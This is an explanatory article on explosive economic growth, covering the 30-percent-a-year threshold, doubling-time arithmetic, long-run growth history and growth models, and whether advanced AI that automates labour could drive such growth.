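# Explosive economic growth: what more than 30 percent a year would be, and what it would mean for history

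## What growth of more than 30 percent a year is

Explosive economic growth is growth of the whole world economy by more than 30 percent a year. At 30 percent a year, an economy doubles in a little over two and a half years and grows almost fourteenfold in ten. The world economy has grown by about 3 percent a year since 1900, and no year on record comes close to 30. The term is used in a debate between growth economists and people who forecast artificial intelligence (AI), mostly about machines that could do nearly all the work people do now. They disagree about whether such growth could happen, how long it could last, and whether it would compress a century of history into a few years. They also use the term to mean rather different things.

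### Gross world product

Gross world product (GWP) is the equivalent of gross domestic product for the whole world. *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth* (2021), a summary Tom Davidson wrote for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, defines it in two ways. The simpler is the number of people in the world multiplied by their average income. A world of 8 billion people with an average income of 10,000 dollars has a GWP of 80 trillion dollars, which doubles if either the population or the average income doubles.

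Davidson's other definition of GWP is the value of everything the world economy produces in a year, both goods (food, clothes, books) and services (haircuts, doctors' appointments, teaching). The two totals roughly match because every dollar someone spends becomes someone else's income. The price of a haircut goes to the barber, the barber's landlord and whoever made the scissors. Under this definition, GWP can double because people make twice as many things, or because they make the same number of things, each worth twice as much, as when a better phone replaces a worse one.

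Growth rates in this debate are real growth rates, which means statisticians have removed the effect of rising prices. If every price doubled overnight and nothing else changed, people would spend twice as many dollars on the same food and haircuts, so nominal GWP would double while real GWP stayed the same. The correction is harder when the goods themselves change, because someone has to judge how much of a phone's higher price reflects a better phone. Many complaints about GWP as a measure start with this problem.

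GWP is a total, so its parts can grow at very different rates. Davidson points out that fundamental physics might advance no faster than today during explosive growth, provided other sectors make up for it. Growth can also differ between countries, but if the rest of the world kept growing at 3 percent, a country that produces a quarter of world output would have to grow by 111 percent in a single year to raise world growth to 30 percent.

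### Doubling times

An economy that grows at a rate *g* is (1 + *g*) times as large after one year and (1 + *g*)^*t* times as large after *t* years. It has doubled when (1 + *g*)^*t* = 2. Taking logarithms of both sides gives the doubling time:

*t* = ln 2 / ln(1 + *g*)

For 30 percent that is 0.693 / 0.262, or 2.6 years.

| Growth per year | Doubling time | Size after ten years (start = 1) |
|---|---|---|
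| 2 percent | 35 years | 1.22 |
| 3 percent | 23 years | 1.34 |
| 10 percent | 7.3 years | 2.6 |
| 20 percent | 3.8 years | 6.2 |
| 30 percent | 2.6 years | 13.8 |

Dividing 70 by the growth rate gives a good estimate of the doubling time at the top of the table, but at 30 percent it gives 2.3 years instead of 2.6. The last column matters more for what follows. Growing at 30 percent instead of 20 more than doubles the size of the economy at the end of the decade, though the step is much smaller than the one from 3 to 20.

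### Ten times faster than what

People who write about explosive growth nearly always describe it as ten times faster than today's growth, but they use one of two different figures for today's rate.

Frontier growth is the growth of output per person in the richest and most technologically advanced economies, for which economists usually take the United States as the example. It has run at about 2 percent a year since the late nineteenth century. Gross world product (GWP) has grown faster, by an average of about 3 percent a year since 1900, because it also includes population growth and catch-up growth, the faster growth of poorer countries as they adopt methods already in use elsewhere. Davidson's longer report, *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021), splits GWP growth into these three components.

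The meaning of the phrase depends a good deal on the baseline. Ten years of 30 percent growth would multiply output by 13.8. The world economy would need about 89 years to grow that much at 3 percent a year, and about 132 years at 2 percent. Counting back from 2026, those periods would start in 1937 and 1894.

Ten years of growth at 3 percent add up to 34 percent, because each year's growth builds on the last. A single year at 30 percent therefore falls a little short of ten years at 3 percent, and ten years at 30 percent equal about 89 years at 3 percent. Davidson's statement that ten years of explosive growth would bring as much progress as the past hundred is a fair rounding of that figure.

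Another problem with the figure of 132 years is that it compares growth of total output with growth of output per person. If population grew by 1 percent a year during the boom, output per person would grow by 28.7 percent a year, and ten years of that would equal about 127 years of frontier growth. Adjusting for population makes little difference at 30 percent, but at 2 or 3 percent it determines which baseline one is using.

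### Where the threshold came from

The 30 percent line came from an attempt to define how much AI would have to change the world to count as "transformative". Ajeya Cotra, then a senior research analyst at Open Philanthropy, was trying to forecast when such AI would arrive. In an interview with Daniel Filan (2021), *Forecasting Transformative AI*, she described it as software with as much impact on the world as the agricultural or industrial revolution. To make this definition testable, she translated it into growth ten times as fast, with the economy doubling every two and a half years instead of every twenty-five.

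Cotra defined a technology by its effect on growth so she could refer to what could be very good or very bad about AI without first settling whether it would be one program or many, or answering people who ask whether a machine can love. She accepted that this made the definition less concrete, since it doesn't describe what the software looks like or does.

Doubling in two and a half years means growing 32 percent a year. Davidson, though, reports the threshold in Cotra's draft as roughly 20 to 30 percent. Over a decade, growth of 20 percent a year multiplies output by about 6, and growth of 30 percent by about 14. Davidson himself chose 30 percent. He wanted to find out whether economics gave grounds for dismissing Cotra's forecasts. If one could be confident that GWP would keep growing by about 3 percent a year until 2100, then transformative AI in her sense could not arrive this century,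 whatever happened in computer science. So he asked how plausible it was that growth would exceed 30 percent, about ten times the current rate.

Thirty percent is therefore a convention. It is ten times a growth rate of 3 percent and has no special significance in growth theory; an economy that grows by 28 percent a year is not a different kind of economy from one that grows by 32. Had Davidson started from the 3.5 percent that the Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* gives as the historical average for the world, ten times faster would have meant 35 percent. The 30 percent figure is still in use. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) has an "intelligence explosion" scenario in which growth reaches 15 percent in 2027 and 30 percent from 2028 onwards. It cites Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who wrote of 30 percent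 a year and beyond, "quite possibly multiple doublings a year". Two doublings in one year make growth of 300 percent, so the scenario's 30 percent is at the low end of the range he described.

### Rival definitions

Tamay Besiroglu, a researcher at the institute Epoch AI, has used at least two definitions. *The Great Inflection?*, his 2023 debate with the economist Matt Clancy, discusses growth of at least ten times the annual rate of the past century, sustained for at least a decade. Clancy started from 2 percent growth per person, the rate at the economic frontier, and arrived at 20 percent. He observed that ten years at that rate would equal about 90 years of progress at the old pace. Besiroglu also spoke of growth of about 20 percent, but in GWP. That is less than seven times the usual GWP growth rate of about 3 percent, and a decade of it would equal only about 62 years of ordinary growth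 in the world economy. Tenfold growth in GWP would be about 30 percent a year.

The definition is even looser in *Tamay Besiroglu on Explosive Growth from AI*, an episode of the podcast Hear This Idea. Besiroglu starts from frontier economies, whose total output grows by about 3 percent a year, and compares a tenfold rise in that rate to the acceleration that the Industrial Revolution brought. The host's introduction describes the world economy doubling every five years or less, but doubling in five years requires growth of only about 15 percent a year.

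*Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu 2023), a review of the arguments on both sides, gives the most careful definition. It counts growth as explosive when real GWP in some year exceeds 130 percent of its highest level in any earlier year. The comparison with the earlier peak keeps a mere recovery from a catastrophe from counting. If a catastrophe cut GWP from 100 to 60 and GWP rose to 84 the next year, that would be growth of 40 percent, but it would not be explosive because GWP would still be below 130. The definition uses output as measured by statistical agencies, under conditions at least as good as those in today's frontier economies, with new kinds of products included and samples taken often enough. Growth that these measurements missed would not count.

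Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, used doubling times rather than a growth rate to distinguish a slow AI "takeoff" from a fast one. A takeoff is AI's passage from having little influence on the world to having an overwhelming one. His 2018 proposal, which AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020) quotes in full, is that a takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. Likewise, an eight-year doubling should come before a two-year one. Output doubles in eight years at annual growth of 9 percent, in four years at 19 percent, in two years at 41 percent and in one year at 100 percent. Davidson's 30 percent falls between the four-year and two-year rates.

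Christiano's test concerns the order in which growth rates occur, while the others concern how high growth gets. It bears on whether the world would get any warning, because a world that passes it grows extremely fast for some years before growing even faster. AI Impacts, a research group, looked for past cases in which output doubled in some number of years without first having doubled in four times as many. It found two apparent cases, both from 3000 BC or earlier.

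Eliezer Yudkowsky objected that growth might never pass through these stages. He mainly expects the world economy to keep growing by about 5 percent a year until AI kills everyone within seconds. He would accept Christiano's terms only if machines consuming the solar system over a few days counted as the first one-year doubling, and he would then bet that no four-year doubling came before it. Even if his forecast is wrong, it shows a problem with any definition based on output. In his scenario, the greatest upheaval in history would not appear in the growth figures while anyone was alive to compile them.

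Cotra has since moved towards a different measure. In Planned Obsolescence's *Not all short timelines are created equal*, she measures a takeoff by how many years of progress, at the old human pace, physical technologies such as batteries, materials and robotics make in each calendar year. She still regards GWP as an important measure, but one that brings complications her argument did not need. Her unit is close to the one in the conversions above, but it counts technological progress instead of output.

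### A fast year, a fast decade, and growth that speeds up

Definitions of explosive growth differ on whether a single year above 30 percent is enough. Suppose the world economy grows by 30 percent in one year, taking output to a new record, and by 3 percent in each of the next nine. It ends the decade about 1.7 times as large as it began, compared with 1.34 times for an ordinary decade and 13.8 times for ten years at 30 percent. That one year counts as explosive growth under Erdil and Besiroglu's rule, but not under the ten-year rule in *The Great Inflection?*. If the economy instead grows by 20 percent every year for ten years, it never meets Davidson's 30 percent threshold, yet it ends up more than six times as large and qualifies as explosive on Clancy's reading of "tenfold". For anyone interested in how growth affects the course of history, this second case is plainly the more dramatic.

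Growth this fast may or may not be steady, however long it lasts. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, a 2023 review by the economists Philip Trammell and Korinek of what growth models imply about full automation, uses a simple case in which machines can do all the work, including building more machines. Suppose each machine can build 0.3 of a new machine in a year, nothing wears out, and the economy puts all its output into new machines. The stock of machines then grows by 30 percent a year, and so does output, for as long as those conditions last. This growth is steady, so the doubling time stays the same however large the economy gets.

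If the machines also get better at building machines, the growth rate itself rises, which economists call super-exponential growth. In Trammell and Korinek's illustration, the number of robots doubles in the first year and triples in the second. When the machines' productivity improves at a constant percentage rate, the growth rate rises without limit, but output remains finite at every date.

Some equations go further and give infinite output on a particular day, which is a growth singularity. David Roodman, a colleague of Davidson's who fitted a growth model to estimates covering 12,000 years, sets out the idea in a comment on *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, a draft about long-run growth. His equation is roughly

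*g* = *s* × *y*^*B*

where *g* is the growth rate, *y* is the size of the economy, *s* is a constant and *B* sets how strongly size feeds back into growth. If *B* is 0, size makes no difference and growth is exponential at the rate *s*. If *B* is 1, the growth rate is proportional to the size of the economy, so an economy twice as large grows twice as fast. For any *B* above 0, solving the equation gives infinite output after 1 / (*B* × *g*₀) years, where *g*₀ is the growth rate at the start.

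With *B* equal to 1 and growth starting at 3 percent a year, that comes to 33 years and four months. The first doubling takes about 17 years, the next 8, then 4, then 2. Each takes half as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time. Annual growth reaches 30 percent after 30 years and 300 percent after 33, and output becomes infinite four months after that. This path passes Christiano's test, since its four-year doubling ends well before its first one-year doubling starts.

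Davidson notes that the curve Roodman fitted to the historical estimates reaches infinity by 2047, and lists this implication among the objections to models of this kind. No economy can produce an infinite amount, so the equation must fail before that date. Whether growth becomes explosive, and for how long, depends on when it fails. In the worked example, a breakdown in the twenty-fifth year, with growth still near 12 percent, would leave no explosive growth, while a breakdown in the thirty-second would leave three years of it.

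## How 30 percent compares with past growth

The world economy is about 46,000 times as large as it was at the end of the last ice age. In *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, David Roodman (2020) estimates that world output, adjusted for prices, rose from 1.6 billion dollars a year in 10,000 BCE to 73.6 trillion in 2019. That growth took about 12,000 years, and at 30 percent a year it would take 41.

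### From millennia to decades

Gross world product (GWP) took about 3,000 years to double around ten thousand years ago, according to Davidson. Doubling still took centuries until about 1700, and it has taken 20 to 30 years since 1900. Annual growth first passed 0.03 percent in about 5000 BCE, 0.3 percent in about 1400 and 3 percent shortly after 1900. The first of these tenfold rises took some 6,400 years and the second took about 500. Going from 3 to 30 percent would be another tenfold rise.

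Before 1800, economic growth was mostly population growth. Roodman assumes a subsistence income of 400 dollars a year per person in 10,000 BCE. For later dates he uses the economic historian Angus Maddison's estimates of 467 dollars in the year 1, 453 in 1000 and 566 in 1500. Average income therefore rose by about 40 percent in 11,500 years, while population rose about a hundredfold, so population growth closely approximates economic growth over this period. In *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993), the economist Michael Kremer compiled a population series that goes back a million years. The doubling times below are calculated from his numbers.

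| Period | World population, millions | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200,000–10,000 BCE | 1 to 4 | under 0.00073 percent | over 95,000 years |
| 10,000 BCE–1 CE | 4 to 170 | 0.037 percent | about 1,850 years |
| 1–1600 | 170 to 545 | 0.073 percent | about 950 years |
| 1600–1800 | 545 to 900 | 0.25 percent | about 280 years |
| 1800–1900 | 900 to 1,625 | 0.59 percent | about 120 years |
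| 1900–1990 | 1,625 to 5,333 | 1.3 percent | about 50 years |

The figures in the early rows are uncertain. Roodman takes his margins of error from HYDE, a database that climate modellers use. They are 1 percent for 2000, 5 percent for 1900, 25 percent for 1700, 75 percent for the year 1 and 100 percent for 10,000 BCE. Published estimates of past population rarely differ by more than 30 percent, but this agreement is weak evidence of accuracy because the demographers largely copied and adjusted one another's figures.

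The 3,000-year doubling time depends heavily on the period chosen. In Kremer's series, population grows only from 4 to 5 million between 10,000 and 5000 BCE, a pace at which doubling would take more than 15,000 years. It then nearly triples in the next two thousand years. Doubling takes about 2,900 years when averaged over the eight thousand years to 2000 BCE, so "around 3,000 years" is a reasonable summary of the whole period, but it poorly describes both the slow growth before 5000 BCE and the faster growth afterward.

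Income figures for these periods are partly assumptions. Brad DeLong (1998) built the first output series to reach back a million years, but Maddison's estimates of income per person then began only in 1820. For earlier dates, DeLong assumed that income had moved with population growth as it did in the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. His method has income rising from 404 to 494 dollars between the years 1 and 1000, whereas Maddison later estimated a slight fall. Roodman's rule for filling gaps makes income rise and fall with population, so in his series average income drops after the Black Death, when historians think Europeans' incomes rose.

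### Two percent at the frontier

The record is much better for rich countries over the past century and a half, and it looks quite different. On a logarithmic scale, American output per person since 1870 is close to a straight line. Davidson finds only one real interruption, the Great Depression of the 1930s. In that time Americans electrified their homes and factories, learned to make fertiliser, plastics and antibiotics in bulk, and put computers into nearly every office. None of these changes raised the growth rate for long. Growth has, if anything, slowed in the last twenty years.

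One interpretation is that each wave of technology kept growth going as the previous wave ran out, so the steady 2 percent already includes the effects of several technological revolutions. An economist who holds this view would expect the next great invention to sustain 2 percent growth as well. But the regularity is partly American, since growth has been less even in England and in Western Europe as a whole. It also doesn't go back very far, because Roodman's average for the United States since 1820 is 1.7 percent, which implies that growth was slower before 1870.

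### The fastest countries

Japan's economy grew by between 9 and 10 percent a year from the mid-1950s until 1973. South Korea's grew by 8 or 9 percent a year for about three decades from the early 1960s. China's official statistics, which many economists think are too high, show average growth of about 9.5 percent a year for the four decades after 1978. At that rate an economy doubles in less than eight years and grows nearly fortyfold in 40 years. These are the fastest long runs of growth among large countries, at about a third of the 30 percent threshold.

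During the Second World War, the United States economy grew by 17 to 19 percent in each of the years 1941, 1942 and 1943, according to official figures, which made it about 64 percent larger in three years. Growth fell to 8 percent in 1944, and output shrank by more than a tenth in 1946. About one worker in seven was unemployed in 1940, so much of the boom came from putting idle people and factories back to work. Some very small economies have grown by more than 30 percent for a year or so. Guyana's grew by about 60 percent in 2022, soon after oil began to flow from its offshore fields.

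Catch-up growth is weak evidence of how fast the most advanced economies can grow. Japanese firms in 1955 could license or copy methods that American firms had spent decades developing, and Japan's growth slowed as it caught up. Roodman treats such episodes as transitional for this reason. Oil booms and wartime mobilisation are transitional too, since a country can discover a particular oilfield or employ its unemployed only once.

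But these episodes are also evidence against explosive growth. Japan, South Korea and China could use existing ideas, and they had high savings and governments bent on growth, yet their economies still took seven or eight years to double. They had to build plants, train workers and move people out of farming. If this work limits growth to about 10 percent even when the inventing is already done, faster invention alone won't produce 30 percent. The reply is that all three countries relied on human workers, whose numbers grew by only a percent or two a year.

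### The loop between people and ideas

The usual explanation for the long acceleration is the ideas feedback loop. Davidson illustrates it with a small, poor population that needs 100 new ideas, such as a better way of planting or a custom that prevents illness, before it can feed twice as many people. The first 100 ideas take 3,000 years. The doubled population has more people to come up with ideas, so the next 100 might take 1,000 years and the 100 after that 300.

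Kremer turned this into a model with two parts. In the first, output depends on technology *A*, population *p* and a fixed amount of land:

*Y* = *A* × *p*^*α*

Here *α* is less than 1, because each extra worker on the same land adds less than the last. Income per person is then *A* / *p*^(1 − *α*). When income is above subsistence, population grows until income falls back to that level, so better technology supports more people at the same standard of living. Population therefore grows 1 / (1 − *α*) times as fast as technology. If *α* is two thirds, a 1 percent improvement in technology eventually supports 3 percent more people.

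The other part says where technology comes from. Each person has the same small chance *g* of inventing something useful, and everyone can use an invention once it exists. Twice as many people therefore produce twice as many inventions, and technology grows at the rate *g* × *p*. Combining the two parts gives

growth rate of population = *g* × *p* / (1 − *α*)

so the growth rate is proportional to the population itself. This is the case *B* = 1 of Roodman's equation. When Kremer let the data choose the exponent on population, he got 1.03, with a standard error of 0.08, against the 1 that his model predicts.

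He also used a test that doesn't depend on the shape of the curve. Around 10,000 BCE the ice caps melted, the sea covered the land bridges, and people in five places lost contact with one another: the Old World, the Americas, mainland Australia, Tasmania and Flinders Island, which covers 680 square kilometres near Tasmania. If more people produce more ideas, the places with more land, and so more people at the start, should have had better technology when Europeans reconnected them after 1492.

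The regions' levels of technology matched the predicted order exactly. The Old World was the most advanced, followed by the Americas, which had farming, cities and elaborate calendars. Mainland Australians were hunters and gatherers. Tasmanians lacked the mainlanders' boomerangs, spear-throwers and stone tools with handles, and archaeological evidence shows that they had once made bone tools but lost the skill. The people of Flinders Island had died out about 4,000 years after the sea cut them off. If population had nothing to do with technology, the chance of getting the right order would be one in 24 for four regions and one in 120 for five.

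The test has only five observations and cannot separate the effect of population from the effects of other things that come with a large landmass. Davidson points out, for example, that Eurasia seems to have had better plants and animals to domesticate than Australia. Kremer's model also ranks the regions much better than it predicts their population densities. When he set it to match the Old World's density in 1500, it predicted 0.056 people per square kilometre for the Americas, where his own estimate was 0.36. The test supports the claim that larger populations invent more, but it doesn't show how smoothly growth sped up within Eurasia, where most people lived.

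### Why the acceleration stopped

*Understanding growth in Europe, 1700-1870* (2009) points out that Kremer's model has no steady state. Population and technology explode together unless people start having fewer children once incomes pass some level. People in the richer countries began to do so from about 1880. Extra output, which had previously led to more people, then led mostly to higher incomes, and this ended the feedback that had made growth accelerate. This change, called the demographic transition, has since spread to most of the world, and the average number of births per woman fell from 4.97 in the early 1950s to 2.47 in the late 2010s. *What Was the Industrial Revolution?* describes the fall in population growth in wealthy economies as a puzzle for the theories of Malthus and Ricardo, who expected wealth to bring more people.

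The broken loop explains why growth stopped speeding up. It needs one more piece to explain why growth stayed near 2 percent, since the number of people and of researchers went on rising. Charles Jones, a growth economist, supplied it by dropping the assumption that inventions get no harder. In his version technology grows at the rate

*g* × *p* / *A*^(1 − *φ*)

where *φ* is less than 1, so that a more advanced technology takes more people to improve by another percent. Growth is steady only if the number of people rises fast enough to offset the rising difficulty. The steady rate works out at *n* / (1 − *φ*), where *n* is the growth rate of the population doing the inventing. If *φ* is one half, a value Jones used in simulating long-run history, population growth of 1 percent a year gives technological growth of 2 percent.

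Davidson thinks there is about a 75 percent chance that exponential population growth ultimately explains the recent steady rise in incomes. But Roodman notes that American population growth fell from 2.9 percent a year in the 1820s to 0.7 percent in the 2010s, while economic growth per person barely changed. However, inventions also benefit other countries. Kremer's example is Belgium, which is rich because it can use what the rest of the world has invented. So the relevant population is the world's researchers, whose number multiplied throughout the twentieth century.

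On the same account, growth could begin to speed up again if output could be turned into more minds by some means other than having children, and in Davidson's argument AI is that means.

### Carrying the curve forward

Roodman forecasts GWP from its history alone, without relying on AI or any other particular cause. He treats that history as one outcome of a random process, much as financial economists treat the path of a share price. In each small interval, growth follows his equation plus a constant for depreciation and a random shock. A shock such as a plague that delays an invention by a century therefore changes the path of GWP from then on.

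Fitted to data since 10,000 BCE, the model gives a *B* of 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05, which means that the growth rate rises by about 46 percent each time the world economy doubles. Most of the historical figures fall between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the model's predictions from the previous figure. When the model is run forward from 2019, the chance that output never becomes infinite is about 1 in 10^69, and the median date for infinite output is 2047, which Davidson lists as an objection. Davidson reports a median of 2043 for the first year of growth above 30 percent, with an 80 percent range from 2034 to 2065.

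Roodman doesn't believe that output will be infinite in 2047. His best argument is that the 150 years of 2 percent growth are the part of the record that needs explaining, and that they might be a pause. If more output leads to more population, capital and technology, as it did for most of history, standard growth theory produces acceleration or collapse, and almost never a constant rate. Economists get steady growth by assuming that some input, usually technology, grows steadily for reasons outside the model. Davidson looked for a convincing theory in which constant growth arises by itself, and found that most candidates need some parameter to have exactly the right value.

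Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, describes the history that Roodman fits with a curve as a series of jumps. His *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998) fits three modes of steady growth to world output since 2 million BCE. Output doubled every 224,000 years under hunting, every 909 years under farming, and every 6.3 years under industry. His equation combines the modes by (*x*^*a* + *y*^*a*)^(1/*a*), where a larger *a* means a more abrupt change from one mode to the next. Farming replaced hunting sharply, with an *a* of 2.4, while industry has been replacing farming slowly, with an *a* of 0.094.

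Each growth mode was more than a hundred times faster than the one before. If another mode brings a similar jump, the world economy would double every one to three weeks. Hanson estimates that this could start within a century. Thirty percent a year would be very slow by comparison. Hanson calls these suggestions "fantastic", but adds that forecasts of the earlier jumps would have seemed just as fantastic at the time.

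His evidence for the size of the jump is three ratios, one of which compares the growth of hunter populations with the growth of animal brains over 550 million years. He did test the method against a past date, which few writers in this field do. Using only data up to 1900, one version of the model predicted that world output would grow 35-fold in the twentieth century, and it grew 37-fold. The version he prefers predicted 22-fold. That version also implies that growth should have been approaching nearly 12 percent a year, a doubling every 6.3 years, as industry displaced what was left of the older economy. Instead, according to Roodman's figures, world output took 19 years to double after 2000.

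### A change that happened once

Economists who trust the recent record see the Industrial Revolution as a change that cannot happen twice. *Malthus to Solow* (Prescott and Hansen 1999) supports this view with a model in which the same good can be produced in two ways. One uses land, labour and capital, like a farm, and the other uses only labour and capital, like a factory. Both improve at constant rates that the model takes as given. At first the factory method is too unproductive for anyone to use, and population growth cancels out the farm method's gains because more people must share the same land. Once the factory method becomes profitable, firms adopt it, land no longer holds production back, and incomes start to rise.

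Growth of income per person rises from about zero to a modern rate even though technology doesn't speed up in either sector and people's preferences stay the same. An economy can escape its dependence on land only once, so there is no reason to expect a repeat. By Davidson's count, most papers on very long-run growth explain the Industrial Revolution by some structural change of this kind.

Kremer disliked such models because they reduce most of history to stagnation, despite the wheel, Euclid's geometry, the plough and the compass. A more serious weakness for forecasting is that they take the pace of technology as given. Prescott and Hansen explain why incomes rose once a better method became worth using, but not how many better methods there are. Their model therefore can't rule out another jump in growth, because there may be other methods that aren't yet profitable. The move to farming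 looks like an earlier step of the same kind, which makes it harder to call the Industrial Revolution unique.

Sceptics can also point to the slowdown since the 1960s. A passage quoted in the discussion of the blog post *Hyperbolic growth* notes that the world economy grew by about 6 percent a year around 1965 and by about 3.5 percent three doublings later. It calls such a lull unprecedented and suggests that the highest growth rates in history may already be behind us. But Kremer's figures contain a lull nearly as long, measured in doublings. Population grew by 0.14 percent a year between 1000 and 500 BCE, and it didn't grow faster than that until after 1000 CE, by which time it had more than doubled twice. The fast growth of the 1960s also owed a lot to a peak in population growth and to countries catching up after the war.

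### What the data before 1500 can bear

If the growth rate rose steadily from 5000 BCE to 1900, a self-reinforcing feedback loop is a good explanation. If it was roughly flat until 1500 and then rose once, over four centuries, the record contains only one slow increase, and a curve fitted to it is a poor guide to the next century. Davidson grants that the data are consistent with a roughly flat rate until 1500.

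Roodman tested his result by altering the historical figures. Lowering every observation by its margin of error moved the median date of infinity from 2047 to 2050, and raising them all moved it to 2043. The result therefore changes little if historians' estimates are consistently too high or too low. The test doesn't cover errors in the shape of the growth path, such as estimates of growth that are too low in one millennium and too high in the next, and that shape is what the two sides disagree about.

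Other changes to Roodman's data have a much larger effect. He also fitted a longer series that includes three estimates of world output from before 10,000 BCE. In that version, an economy starting in 1 million BCE has a 98 percent chance of never exploding. When he left out the three estimates and started in 10,000 BCE, the chance fell to about 1 in 6 billion. The two figures are for different starting points, and he thinks the arrival of language justifies the later one. Still, a probability that changes this much with three guesses about Stone Age output is not reliable.

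The model does worst on the recent figures, which are the most reliable. Output grew faster than the model predicts in the nineteenth century and has grown more slowly than it predicts since 1960. With a *B* of 0.55, the growth rate should have roughly tripled over the three doublings of output since 1965, but it fell by almost half. When Roodman used data only up to 2000, the median date at which output becomes infinite was 2031. Adding data through 2019 moved that date to 2047. When the same equation is fitted to income per person alone, its median path reaches infinity by 6600 BCE.

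Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot had already fitted a curve of this type in 1960, using two thousand years of population estimates. It reached infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. Population growth peaked at about 2 percent a year in the 1960s and has since fallen to about 1 percent. The curve described the past well but failed because people began to have fewer children, which the researchers could not have predicted from the earlier data.

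*Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* focuses on rejecting *B* = 1, the strict proportionality that Kremer found for population. Roodman replied that this is the wrong target, since any *B* above zero still gives growth that speeds up without limit. That is mathematically correct, but fitting a smooth curve through a single slow step also produces a positive *B*, so a positive estimate can't settle whether there was a loop or a step. Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth*, which defends the idea of a loop, calls the past data only a "reasonable (though ambiguous) fit".

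The evidence favours the view that the loop was real, because the five isolated regions and the timing of the demographic transition both fit it and neither depends on estimates of ancient output. Something else happened around 1800, since growth in the nineteenth century was too fast for the loop alone to explain. Kremer also found a break around 1800 when he ended his data in 1960. These findings alone don't give a forecast. For the next few years, Davidson would rely mainly on the steady record, where the data are recent and good. The further ahead he looks, the more weight he would give to the long acceleration. Growth slowed for a thousand years after the year 1 before it picked up again, and he doesn't think 120 steady years are enough to rule out another rise.

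Growth could also slow. If steady growth depends on a growing number of researchers, it should weaken as populations stop growing, and even in the United Nations' high projection, world population growth falls to 0.7 percent a year by 2100. Catch-up growth will also fade as more countries reach the frontier. Davidson puts a probability of at least 25 percent on the world economy slowing by 2100 to a doubling every 50 years or so, which is growth of about 1.4 percent a year. At that rate, the world economy would take about 190 years to grow as much as it would in ten years at 30 percent.

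## The case that output could double every two to three years

Both steady growth near 2 percent a year and the slowdown that may follow it depend on how many people work and invent. Davidson, Erdil, Besiroglu and others who take explosive growth seriously ask what would happen if output could be used to add workers as easily as it is now used to add machines. The algebra is simple, and most of the disagreement is about the numbers that go into it.

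### Why machines alone stop paying

Economists usually describe production with an equation such as

*Y* = *A* × *K*^*a* × *L*^(1 − *a*)

where *Y* is output, *K* is capital (machines, buildings and equipment), *L* is labour and *A* is total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital combined. The exponent *a* is about one third. Doubling both capital and labour doubles output, since a second set of factories with a second set of workers can do whatever the first set does. Doubling capital alone raises output by only 26 percent, because 2 to the power of one third is 1.26. Davidson's explanation is that if machines keep arriving and workers don't, the workers eventually have their hands full with the machines they already run.

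People add to capital by saving part of output and spending it on new machines, while old machines wear out. The growth rate of capital is therefore

*s* × *Y*/*K* − *δ*

where *s* is the saving rate and *δ* is depreciation, the share of capital that wears out each year. Suppose people save a quarter of output, a year's output is worth a third of the capital stock, and 5 percent of the stock wears out. Capital then grows by 0.25 × 1/3 − 0.05, or 3.3 percent, in the first year. But each new machine adds less than the one before, so *Y*/*K* falls. By the time the stock has doubled, *Y*/*K* has dropped from 0.33 to 0.21, and capital grows by only a quarter of a percent a year. Soon after that, saving only replaces what wears out, and output stops at 29 percent above its starting level.

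Saving more raises the ceiling on output, but not by much. Even if people saved all their income, output would stop growing at about 2.6 times its original level. In models of this kind, growth lasts only if the workforce keeps growing or technology keeps improving.

### When machines do all the work

Now suppose a machine can do anything a worker can. Savers can then buy ordinary machines and machine workers in whatever proportion pays best. When the total stock doubles, both kinds double, so output doubles too. Let *K* count both kinds. Output per unit of capital no longer falls as capital piles up, and capital and output grow together at the rate

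*g* = *s* × *Y*/*K* − *δ*

for as long as the three numbers stay the same. Trammell and Korinek's economy of machines that build machines is the case where people save everything and nothing wears out.

With the numbers used above, the formula gives growth of 3.3 percent a year, about as fast as the world economy has grown since 1900, even though machines have replaced every worker. With a saving rate of 0.4, annual output equal to the whole capital stock, and depreciation of 0.1, it gives 30 percent. The table shows which of the changes matters most.

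| Saving rate | Output per unit of capital | Depreciation | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1/3 | 0.05 | 3.3 percent |
| 0.4 | 1/3 | 0.05 | 8.3 percent |
| 1 | 1/3 | 0.05 | 28 percent |
| 0.25 | 1 | 0.05 | 20 percent |
| 0.4 | 1 | 0.1 | 30 percent |

Replacing labour removes the ceiling on growth, but the speed of growth depends on how quickly machines repay their cost. If a machine takes three years to produce output worth its own price, even an economy that saves all its income will grow by less than 30 percent a year. An economy with an ordinary saving rate could get most of the way to 30 percent if machines repaid their cost in one year. People who expect explosive growth therefore have to show that machine workers would be cheap as well as capable.

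### What a machine worker would cost

Erdil and Besiroglu try to show this with a model that leaves out technological progress altogether. Output comes from capital and workers, with exponents of 0.3 and 0.7, and a worker can be a person or an AI system that does the same amount of work. If *c* is the cost in dollars of one such system, they find that growth exceeds 30 percent a year when

*c* ≤ *s*^(10/7) × 150,000

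For a rough value of *c*, they start from an estimate that the human brain performs the equivalent of 10^15 calculations a second. They calculate that buying that much computing power costs about 15,000 dollars, roughly a quarter of what a full-time American worker earns in a year. A saving rate of 0.2, which Western countries have often reached, then gives 30 percent growth. This implies that a year's output is worth one and a half times the capital stock. In the United States today it is worth about 0.4 times the stock, so the result depends nearly entirely on machine workers being cheap.

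This result is sensitive to the same assumption. Some estimates of the brain's computing power are 10^16 calculations a second or higher, and at 10^16 an AI worker would cost 150,000 dollars. According to the formula, people would then have to save their entire income for growth to reach 30 percent. If they saved 20 percent, growth would be about 6 percent. Erdil and Besiroglu accept that explosive growth looks unlikely at that price, but they expect the price to fall. Hardware costs have been halving about every two and a half years, and at that rate they would fall by a factor of ten in a little over eight years.

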